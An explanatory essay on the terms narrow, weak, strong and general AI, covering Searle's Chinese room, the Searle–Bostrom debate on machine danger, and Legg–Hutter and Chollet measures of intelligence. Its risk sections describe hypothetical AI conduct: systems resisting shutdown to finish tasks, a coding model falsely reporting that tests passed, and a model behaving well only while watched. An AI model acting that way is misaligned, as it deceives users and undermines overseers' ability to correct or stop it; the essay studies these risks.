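# Narrow AI, weak AI and general AI: what the labels say about current systems and their safety

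## What "weak", "narrow" and "general" AI mean and where the terms come from

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that does one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess, filtering spam or reading X-rays. Writers usually contrast it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Many also call narrow AI "weak AI" and AGI "strong AI", but the philosopher John Searle introduced "weak" and "strong" to draw a different distinction.

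Reference works commonly hold that narrow AI is the only kind that exists. TechTarget's glossary entry *What is narrow AI (weak AI)?* states that "All forms of modern AI systems can be classified as narrow AI". Glover's *Strong AI vs. Weak AI*, an explainer for the technology site Built In last updated in July 2025, classes both ChatGPT and self-driving cars as narrow AI, arguing that ChatGPT cannot go beyond the specific tasks it was trained for. Yet when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

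The disagreement is partly about what the systems can do and partly about terminology, which affects the conclusions people draw about safety. Glover quotes James Rolfsen, a data analytics executive, who is sure that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue will never enslave anyone "because all Deep Blue knows how to do is play chess". That reasoning is hard to fault for Deep Blue, but whether it also applies to ChatGPT, which Glover gives the same label, depends on what the label means.

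### Searle's "weak" and "strong" AI

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) distinguished weak AI from strong AI. Weak AI is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because it lets researchers state and test their hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI is the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", which literally understands things and whose program also explains how people understand them.

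Searle's main example was a set of programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although that detail is not in the story. Supporters of strong AI took this to show that the machine understood the story. Searle did not object to weak AI, but he argued against strong AI with a thought experiment known as the Chinese room.

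Searle's distinction between strong and weak AI does not depend on how many tasks a machine can do. Schank's programs answered questions about subjects such as restaurants, which makes them narrow by any standard, but they were Searle's leading example of what people claimed for strong AI. Weak AI, in Searle's sense, is an opinion about what computers are good for, not a type of machine, and a researcher could hold it about any computer.

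Later philosophers and textbook writers shifted the meaning slightly. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, weak AI is the view that machines act intelligently, or may one day do so, which leaves open whether they think. AI textbooks divide the idea into two hypotheses. The weak AI hypothesis is that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and the strong AI hypothesis is that machines which act that way are really thinking, not just simulating thought. "Weak AI" had moved from a claim about a research tool to a claim about behaviour. It still set no limit on range, so a machine that did everything a person can do, but had no mind, would confirm the weak AI hypothesis.

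### "Narrow" and "general" AI

Terms for the range of tasks an AI system can do came later and from different people. Gubrud (1997) used "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races, to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in essentially any industrial or military job that calls for intelligence. Examples include managing a mine and planning a battle. Gubrud added that such systems need not be "conscious", since for military purposes it matters only that they can do the work. By this definition, a machine could be an AGI even if Searle was right that no program amounts to a mind.

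Gubrud's phrase did not catch on at the time, and the term spread by another route. In a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalled that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years afterwards. He gives the book's publication year as 2005, but the publisher's record for Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006) lists a first printing in November 2006 and a copyright date of 2007.

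The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly the same idea, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. He used "narrow AI" for systems that perform a specific, useful function that once took human intelligence, and do so at least as well as people. His examples from the mid-2000s include software that reads electrocardiograms or detects credit-card fraud. He used "strong AI" for AI that exceeds human intelligence. Kurzweil's terms therefore contrast range with ability and leave out Searle's question about minds. Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked up "narrow AI" from one of Kurzweil's books. It is less clear whether Kurzweil coined the term or found it elsewhere.

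Goertzel objected to Kurzweil's usage for two reasons. First, the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed an insulting name for existing systems such as Deep Blue, "a rather strong chess player". Second, "strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy. Goertzel was trying to keep the terms apart, but he started to blur them by describing Searle's strong AI as the idea that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it has one. Searle used the term for the claim that the right program would give a system a mind, whatever an observer assumes.

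The book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, contains the contrast that later became standard. It described most AI research of the time as narrow AI, meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra or theorem proving. An AGI would solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains. It would also control itself autonomously, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". This description includes something close to consciousness, which Gubrud had expressly left out of his definition.

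They were more careful about the word "general", pointing out that human intelligence is not all that general either. People are quick at vision, language and social life, which evolution equipped them for, but slow at estimating abstract probabilities. Goertzel repeated in 2011 that every real system has limits and that some are merely more general than others. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, and many levels of it are possible between a chess program and a machine that matches people at everything.

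### How the pairs merged

"Weak AI" and "narrow AI" probably became synonyms because people began using "strong AI" to mean human-level AI. That left "weak AI" as the name for all other AI, which at the time was narrow. Lecture notes from 2019 at Simon Fraser University define strong AI as a system that can do everything a human can do, and weak AI as one that can do *something* as well as a human or better. Neither definition refers to minds. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Weak AI (Narrow AI)*, a draft entry in a glossary on AI and human rights, treats the two names as synonyms and adds that such systems cannot transfer what they learn to tasks outside their speciality.

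Other reference pages mix the question of whether a system has a mind with the question of how much it can do, without making the distinction clear. Glover's summary describes strong AI as machines with human-like consciousness and reasoning, and weak AI as technology that focuses on specific tasks. A system that can do a wide range of tasks but isn't conscious fits neither description. TechTarget notes that some experts would require consciousness and emotions of an AGI, then adds that narrow systems have none of these qualities. A reader who doubts that ChatGPT is conscious could easily conclude that it must be narrow, however many things it can do.

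The confusion is avoidable. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, an introductory course at Aalto University in Finland, asks students to distinguish narrow from general AI and to explain how that differs from the philosophical debate about weak and strong AI. But most people first see the two distinctions treated as one.

### Four separate questions

The labels conflate four questions about a system: whether it has a mind; how many kinds of task it can do (its breadth); how well it does them, usually compared with people (its capability level); and how far it acts without step-by-step human direction (its autonomy). The answers vary independently, as four familiar kinds of system show.

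| System | Mind | Breadth | Capability level | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Almost nobody thinks so | Arithmetic | Far above human | None: it responds to each key press |
| Chess engine | Almost nobody thinks so | One game | Above the best humans | Chooses its own moves, within a game |
| Early large language model | Disputed | Wide: almost any task that fits into text | Low on most tasks | Little: it produces a reply and stops |
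| Current AI agent | Disputed | Very wide, including the use of other software | Expert on many tasks, weaker on others | High: it carries out long tasks with little direction |

Musser's September 2026 article in Scientific American, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, uses two examples to show that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Autonomy is separate from both, since a thermostat can regulate a building for years without direction, though it does only one simple thing.

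Astra is at the other end of the table. Axios describes demonstrations in which it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. The model also helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. These facts describe Astra's breadth, capability level and autonomy, but they don't settle whether it has a mind.

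Some philosophers would dispute that whether a machine has a mind is independent of what it can do. If having a mind consists in enough of the right kind of behaviour, then a machine that did everything people do would have one. Searle denied this, and called it a confusion to credit a machine with understanding because of its output. But even on the behavioural view, a machine could do a great many tasks before it did everything a person does, so the lack of a mind would still be poor evidence that it can do only a few.

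The best-known definitions of AGI combine these properties differently. Gubrud's requires breadth and human-level ability, but not consciousness. Pennachin and Goertzel's requires breadth, autonomy and something like feelings. OpenAI's charter, as Fortune (2025) summarised it, reserves the term for a system that acts autonomously and outperforms people at most economically valuable work, with no requirement for consciousness or feelings. Two people can therefore agree on everything Astra does and still disagree on whether it is an AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now use the term either mean superintelligence, which is AI far beyond the human level, or want to know whether the system is conscious.

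A model that drafts contracts, writes software and explains chemistry, but fails at some things any adult can do, is neither narrow nor, on a strict definition, an AGI. People who rely on the old pairs of terms may still call it narrow because it falls short of AGI. The usual name for it is general-purpose AI, meaning a model that can do a wide range of distinct tasks but need not match people at all of them. Its counterpart is task-specific AI, which developers build and train for a stated task.

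### How developers train the two kinds of system

Much of the difference between task-specific and general-purpose AI comes from training. Suppose a company wants software that detects tumours in chest X-rays. It collects many thousands of images that radiologists have labelled "tumour" or "no tumour". The model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that start at random values. For each image, the model produces a probability for each label, and a training program compares these with the radiologist's answer. A common penalty for error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. The training program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The developers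 then test the model on images it was not trained on.

The finished system takes in X-rays and outputs probabilities for two labels. It may outperform radiologists or do badly at an unfamiliar hospital, but either way it can't do an unrelated task such as writing a letter. Other systems are also task-specific but work differently. Deep Blue relied on searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. Glover describes how MuZero, a later program from Google DeepMind, learned chess and a suite of Atari games by playing them millions of times. It learned from the results of the games instead of a radiologist's labels.

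A large language model is first trained in much the same way, but on a different task. Developers gather an enormous body of text, and the model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The penalty can be the same −ln *p*, where *p* is now the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text because it already contains the correct answers, so developers can use far more of it than any team of experts could label by hand.

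In one sense, then, a language model also trains on a single task, predicting the next word. But it can better predict the next word of a chemistry textbook, a court judgment or a computer program if it has learned some chemistry, law or programming. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas argues that next-word prediction is special among tasks because it requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and the resulting model can be asked to do an open-ended range of things.

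After this first stage, called pretraining, the model is good at continuing text but unreliable at following requests. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, here requests paired with good responses. In a further stage, called reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task and the developers adjust its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from people, other models or an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Developers also train models to use tools such as web browsers. An agent is a model of this kind inside a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, returns the results to it and lets it choose again, often for hours. According to OpenAI, Astra's training run was the company's largest, with more than 100,000 specialised chips, and its first in which other models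 played a significant role in supervision.

The makers of the X-ray system chose its possible outputs in advance, so they can list them. The makers of a language model can steer it towards some abilities and away from others, but they have no complete list of what it learned from the text and discover much of it by testing.

Narrow products can also be built on general-purpose models. A shop that wants an assistant for customer returns can now adapt a general-purpose model by adding instructions or fine-tuning it on past conversations, instead of building one from scratch. Customers may see software that deals only with returns, but the underlying model can still write code or explain chemistry if someone gets past the instructions.

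## Weak AI in the philosophical sense: does danger require a mind?

Calling AI "weak" in Searle's sense means holding that a computer program is not a mind, however well it performs. This can sound reassuring, because a machine with no mind can't want anything and so can't want to hurt anyone. Searle drew this conclusion in 2014, building on the thought experiment he had published in 1980.

### The Chinese room

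Searle imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching some symbols with others purely by their shapes. Unknown to him, they call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he passes back "answers" and the rules "the program". Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. From outside, his answers look equally good in both languages, but he understands only the English stories.

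A computer running the same program would have nothing that the man in the room lacks, so Searle concluded that it would understand nothing either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives the more formal version that he published in 1990, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal: they handle symbols by shape (syntax).
2. Minds have contents: thoughts are about something (semantics).
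3. Syntax alone neither amounts to semantics nor suffices to produce it.
4. So a program alone neither amounts to a mind nor suffices to produce one.

The story of the room supports a limited conclusion, that syntax is not enough for semantics. Searle thought that some machines can think, since brains are machines, and he left open whether other materials could do what brains do. In a reply to the biologist John Maynard Smith in The New York Review of Books, he denied having shown that a computer can't be conscious and claimed only that running a program doesn't guarantee that it is.

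Researchers at Berkeley gave what Searle called the systems reply. They granted that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but argued that he is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders could say that he now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replied that the English one knows the stories are about hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". This mostly restates his view, since the two sides disagree about whether the Chinese subsystem understands. But he fairly complained that his critics' only reason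 for crediting the system with understanding was that it gave the right answers.

In the robot reply, which came from Yale, the computer sits inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have some connection with the things they stand for. Searle responded by putting the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the legs, but he knows none of this and is still only matching shapes. Searle added that people who make this reply give up the original claim, because they accept that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols.

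A later objection applies more directly to today's systems, which are neural networks. In 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that a lone man with a rulebook is nothing like a brain, where many neurons each do a small part of the work, so it is no surprise that one worker doesn't understand the whole. Searle then imagined a gymnasium full of English speakers, each following a few of the rules, and insisted that neither the individuals nor the group understood Chinese. His argument is about all programs, including neural networks.

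According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the debate is inconclusive, and experts still disagree about whether machines can be conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes in *AI and Consciousness* that assigning a substantial probability to conscious AI in the near term is a mainstream view among leading experts. He lists Searle, the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block among those who think it is far off, if possible at all. Some researchers try to combine many theories of consciousness into a single probability that a given system is conscious. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (Hoel, 2026) reports that the latest such model gives anything from 1 to 80 percent, depending on the assumptions.

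### Searle's argument that machines will not turn on us

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, warned that AI far more capable than people might destroy humanity. Searle reviewed it under the title "What Your Computer Can't Know" in the issue of The New York Review of Books dated 9 October 2014. His case against Bostrom has three steps:

1. Computer programs have no beliefs or desires.
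2. Only something with desires can have a motive to harm us.
3. So the fear of hostile machines is misplaced.

Searle accepted that for many purposes only behaviour matters. If a computer can fly a plane or win at chess, he asked, who cares whether it is conscious? But in a passage that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard quotes, Searle wrote that if we fear a maliciously motivated superintelligence, "it is important that the malicious motivation should be real", and it cannot be real without consciousness. Such computers, he wrote, have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He allowed that a person could program robots "to kill every recognizable human in sight". Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, takes him to mean that computers endanger us only when people misuse them, as people can misuse fire or nuclear reactions.

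The claim that programs have no beliefs or desires goes further than the Chinese room thought experiment, which shows at most that a program isn't enough to produce a mind. To conclude that a particular computer has no mind, Searle also needs to show that nothing else about the machine gives it one. He believed that minds depend on causal powers like those of the brain and that existing computers lack them, but that is a separate theory that critics also dispute.

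Most of the published replies didn't contest this point but argued that danger doesn't depend on it. Hibbard (2014) wrote in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle had reviewed alongside Bostrom's, agreed with Searle that digital systems neither think nor know. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Floridi wrote that the pressing problem is what our surroundings increasingly enable such systems to achieve. In his answer, Searle discussed Floridi's theory of information but not this problem.

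The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a longer reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). It points out that Bostrom had deliberately avoided the question of minds. His definition of superintelligence is "noncommittal regarding qualia" (subjective experiences), and a footnote sets aside whether a machine could have "true intentionality" (thoughts that are about things) because the question seemed irrelevant to the book. Bostrom disagreed with Searle about whether machines could have intentionality, but did not base his warning on that disagreement.

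### How a system without desires can do harm

A traditional chess engine shows what Bostrom meant. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies to each, its own next moves, and so on as far ahead as time allows. It scores each position it reaches, giving higher scores to positions that are better for its own side. It then plays the move that leads to the best result if the opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for the engine. Looking just one reply ahead, it picks the move *m* for which the minimum of *V*(*m*, *r*) over all replies *r* is highest, where *V* is the score.

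Suppose one move wins a knight, worth three points, but lets the opponent take the queen, worth nine. Another move wins a pawn, worth one point, whatever the opponent does. The first move scores 3 − 9 = −6 and the second scores +1, so the engine takes the pawn. It protects the queen without fear of losing it. An engine that learns only from wins and losses, as MuZero did, will usually protect its queen too, even though nobody programmed in the queen's value, because losing the queen makes defeat more likely.

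Outside chess, actions rarely have certain results. The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on the control of advanced AI, Russell illustrates this with two bets. A 20 percent chance of $10 is worth $2 on average, and a 5 percent chance of $100 is worth $5, so someone who cares only about average winnings should take the second.

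Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, stresses that expected utility describes a system from the outside and need not match the calculations inside it. An eyelid that shuts before a finger reaches the eye acts rationally without calculating anything. Similarly, a language model that works around obstacles to finish a task can be good at choosing effective actions even if nothing in its program multiplies probabilities by values. Real systems fit the description only roughly, but that can be enough for them to get results.

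These examples show that the claim that only something with desires can have a motive to harm us is ambiguous. The claim is plausible if a motive is something felt, such as hatred or greed, but then the argument rules out only hateful or greedy machines. A motive could also be whatever makes a system reliably steer towards one outcome and away from others, in which case a chess engine has one without feeling anything. Bostrom's warning depends only on this second sense. A commenter in *Searle vs Bostrom*, a 2022 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a similar objection, noting that Searle's comparison of human thought with a spell-checker could not show that computers lack motivation in the sense Bostrom requires.

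Searle denied that Deep Blue literally played chess, since it wasn't conscious of doing so. MIRI answers with a thought experiment in which you are trapped on a giant chess board, and a robotic knight controlled by Deep Blue will crush you if you lose. You would want to know which positions Deep Blue steers towards and how good it is at reaching them, but you wouldn't much care whether it met the definition of a chess player.

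Russell makes the point with a thought experiment. Suppose you analyse a program and find that, when it runs, it will form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity, as a chess program forms and carries out a plan to beat its opponent. If someone then tells you that running it also produces consciousness, your prediction doesn't change, because you based it on the code. Russell concludes, "It's competence, not consciousness, that matters." The Chinese room supports this. Searle built it so that the answers would be indistinguishable from those of someone who understood Chinese, so they would have the same effect on anyone who acted on them.

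In a reply to critics that MIRI quotes, Russell gives two reasons why a system without malice might do harm. First, the goal people give it may not capture everything they care about. When a system optimises some quantities and its goal leaves out others, it will often push the others to extremes. If a factory controller is scored only on output, for instance, nothing in its goal limits how much it pollutes a river to produce more. Second, almost any task is easier to finish for a system that keeps running and has plenty of resources. A sufficiently capable system would therefore tend to avoid shutdown, much as MuZero protects its queen in chess because losing it would make winning harder.

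Damage of the first kind has already happened on a small scale. In 2012, defective code in the trading software of Knight Capital, an American financial firm, made millions of automated trading decisions in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million before tax. The software had no malice and nobody was misusing it, so the case fits neither of the categories Searle considered, machines that hate us and people who use machines to harm others.

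Knight Capital's software was not superintelligent, though, and the case doesn't show that advanced AI will try to take control. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom MIRI also quotes, gives a better reason than Searle does for doubting that it will. Pinker argues that being smart is different from wanting something, and that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection, which machines haven't gone through. His objection applies whether or not the machines are conscious. MIRI answers that a system doesn't need an urge to dominate if gaining resources helps with whatever goal it has, even calculating the digits of pi. Whether real systems will behave this way depends on their training, their abilities and the access people give them.

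Someone could still defend Searle's conclusion by arguing that a machine without consciousness could never become capable enough to be dangerous. Vinding, in *Consciousness*, thinks that consciousness is integral to much of what people excel at, so an entity without it could not outperform us in every area. MIRI concedes that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule this out. But the argument conflicts with the Chinese room, in which perfect performance needs no understanding, and it gives little reason to think current models are safe. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity because of its hacking ability. Either Astra has no mind and that ability doesn't require one, or it has a mind and "weak", in Searle's sense, is the wrong word for it.

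### What a mind would change

Whether a system has a mind would matter for responsibility. Blame normally requires someone who understood what they were doing, or should have. Searle saw tools as extensions of our own purposes, which leaves the responsibility with the people who make and use them. Responsibility is easy to assign when someone programs a robot to kill. It is harder to assign when a system finds a harmful way to finish a harmless task, because the people involved may be guilty of carelessness at most, and on Searle's view the machine isn't guilty of anything.

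A mind could also give the system interests of its own. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) says that systems that can suffer "can be wronged". It cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who fears artificial suffering on a vast scale and has called for a worldwide moratorium until at least 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) quotes an earlier warning that people may mistakenly harm AI systems that matter morally, or care for systems that don't. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) suggests making the problem more tractable by asking about valence (whether a state is good or bad for the system) instead of consciousness in general.

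Whether words like "deceive" apply literally also depends on whether the system has a mind. Searle took it as metaphor when people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. By his standard, a program can't lie, because it has no beliefs to misreport. But suppose a coding model runs no tests and reports that its faulty software passed them all, because such reports earned high scores in training. The user still ends up with a false belief and faulty software. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly treats situational awareness as a model's observable ability to report facts about itself and recognise when people are testing it. It argues that even an unconscious system could use this ability to behave well only while someone is watching.

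Hoel believes that having a mind would change the danger an AI poses. He argues that an AI with good reason to believe it isn't conscious would have no self-centred moral reason to resist shutdown, and that people would find it easier to justify retiring old models, wiping their memories or putting them through unpleasant tests. He therefore wants developers to design systems to which theories of consciousness are as hard as possible to apply. His point about people's decisions is persuasive, since anyone who thinks a model can suffer may hesitate to switch it off. His point about the AI's conduct depends more on what the AI believes about itself than on whether it is conscious. A model with no experiences could still learn from human writing to argue for its own survival, and act accordingly. Hoel accepts that an unconscious AI might resist shutdown for unselfish reasons, and that deception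 and human misuse would remain possible.

Consciousness would not make a system safe either. Some people hope that a conscious AI would understand human values better, but *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) argues that a system could understand those values without being safe, and that philosophers disagree about whether moral understanding requires consciousness.

We can't infer from a system being "weak" in Searle's sense what outcomes it acts to bring about or how much harm it could do in the process. Deep Blue and Astra may both be weak in this sense, but only Astra can write and run software.

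## How breadth is defined and measured

Deep Blue only plays chess and Astra does many kinds of task, so Astra is clearly broader. Other comparisons are harder. People use "narrow" in three senses, and researchers who have tried to measure breadth disagree about which tasks to count, how much weight to give each, and whom to compare a system with.

### Three senses of "narrow"

A system can be narrow in design if its developers built it for one task, in use if people use it for one purpose, or in competence if it can do only one thing. These often occur together, but competence is the best guide to what a system could do if someone used it differently.

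AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is narrow in every sense. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its developers built it for this task, biologists use it for this task, and it can't do unrelated ones such as playing chess or writing a letter.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the same company, is a less clear case because the name covers both a learning method, which starts from the rules of a game and improves by playing against itself, and the trained player that results. DeepMind used the method for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but trained a separate network for each, and the chess network can't play Go. The method is therefore broader than any of its players. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that he knew of no application of AlphaZero outside board games, but in 2022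 DeepMind adapted it to search for faster ways to multiply matrices.

A self-driving car's one job includes reading signs, guessing what a cyclist will do and coping with roadworks. Chollet gives a car that could drive itself anywhere as an example of "broad generalization", because it would have to handle situations its makers never foresaw. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classes the same car as narrow AI, though at or near the top level of skill. The labels can differ even when the car's abilities are agreed, because driving counts as one task or hundreds depending on how finely you divide it.

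A customer-service assistant built on a general-purpose model, like the returns assistant described earlier, is narrow only in use. Wang, Selbst and colleagues argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026) that such a model remains general-purpose even after fine-tuning for a single prediction task. Fine-tuning mostly leaves in place whatever lets the model do many tasks, whereas giving a task-specific system a new task usually means rebuilding it. The European Union's AI Act similarly defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". However, fine-tuning can weaken a model's other abilities, so testing is needed to find out how much breadth is left.

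### Legg and Hutter's sum over all environments

The most ambitious proposal is to score a system on every task that a computer could generate. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", developed this proposal with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

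To make this precise, they describe every task as an exchange between an agent (the system under test) and an environment. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent replies with an action, and this repeats. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and rewards the agent for correctly guessing how many will land heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess. Almost any game, test or problem fits this format.

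The agent's score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Υ(π) is the agent's "universal intelligence". Σ is a sum over every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) therefore halves with every extra bit.

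Environments need to be weighted because there are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they regard preferring the simplest explanation, known as Occam's razor, as part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but people generally wouldn't consider its next value, 58, the intelligent answer.

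The weights strongly affect the score. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in a single environment with a complexity of 20 bits, and nothing anywhere else, scores 2^(−20), or about one millionth. A generalist that earns only 0.1 in a 10-bit environment gets 0.1 × 2^(−10), or about one ten-thousandth, from that environment alone. That is about a hundred times the specialist's total score.

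Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. They compare Deep Blue with a basic learner that keeps a table of the actions it has taken after each observation and the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it would pick up simple patterns in a huge number of environments where Deep Blue would fail. They conclude that the basic learner has more universal intelligence. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom Deep Blue beat, would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

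Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, mainly because of K. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, you could run every program in order of length. But some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all, which is known as the halting problem. You therefore can't always tell whether a shorter program that is still running will eventually produce the right description. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the difficulty to the halting problem and suggests giving more weight to environments that a computer can calculate quickly instead of those with the shortest descriptions. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, agree that the original measure is unsuitable for testing real systems directly and propose an approximation. Any practical test can use only a finite sample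 of environments, which brings back the problem of choosing them.

The exact measure also depends on the choice of programming language, because the same program can be longer in one language than in another. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed amount, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable languages. But since K is an exponent, a language that shortens the description of chess by 20 bits, and leaves other descriptions the same length, gives chess about a million times more weight. The measure is also not defined relative to humans, and Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score very highly on it, since much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

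Even so, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the idea to characterise superintelligence, which must be superhuman across virtually all domains of human interest. AlphaFold and AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, don't qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain.

### Chollet's efficiency at learning new skills

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill, however many tasks the test includes. Developers can make a system skilled at any task they know about in advance, either by building in their own knowledge or by supplying enough training data. His extreme example is a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, with a good response to each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the response. With enough stored examples it could beat any human player, but it would have learned nothing that helped with another game.

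He also gives the real example of OpenAI Five, a system that played a restricted version of the video game Dota 2, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Of two systems that start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent is the one that ends up more skilled. His formula for the intelligence *I* of a system, slightly simplified in notation, is:

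*I* = Avg [ ω · θ · Σ *p*(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

Avg means the average over all the tasks in a chosen range, which Chollet calls the scope. For each task:

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the tester places on solving it.
- *C* is a possible course of training that brings the system up to that level, and *p*(*C*) is the probability of that course. The sign Σ adds up over all such courses, so a system that often fails to reach the level loses marks.
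- *GD* is generalization difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is the share of the shortest solution that someone would still have to write if they already had the untrained system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.
- *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution already present in the system before training.
- *E* is experience, the amount of relevant new information that the training provided, on the same scale.

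Suppose two systems always reach the required skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with *P* = 0.1. One needs experience of 0.4 and the other needs 0.9. The fraction is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1 for the first and 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5 for the second, so the first counts as twice as intelligent on that task, although both end up equally good at it.

The formula separates a learning system from the skilled program it produces. Applied to AlphaZero, it would assess the learning method and treat the finished chess player as only the output. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper used to write down a proof, which don't become more intelligent by recording it.

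His measure can't be calculated exactly either, because *GD*, *P* and *E* all depend on the lengths of shortest programs. As a practical test he created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three examples, on average, of an input grid and its correct output, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or move one shape until it touches another. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge of objects, goals, counting and geometry, which Chollet believes people have from birth or soon after. He kept 200 of them private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

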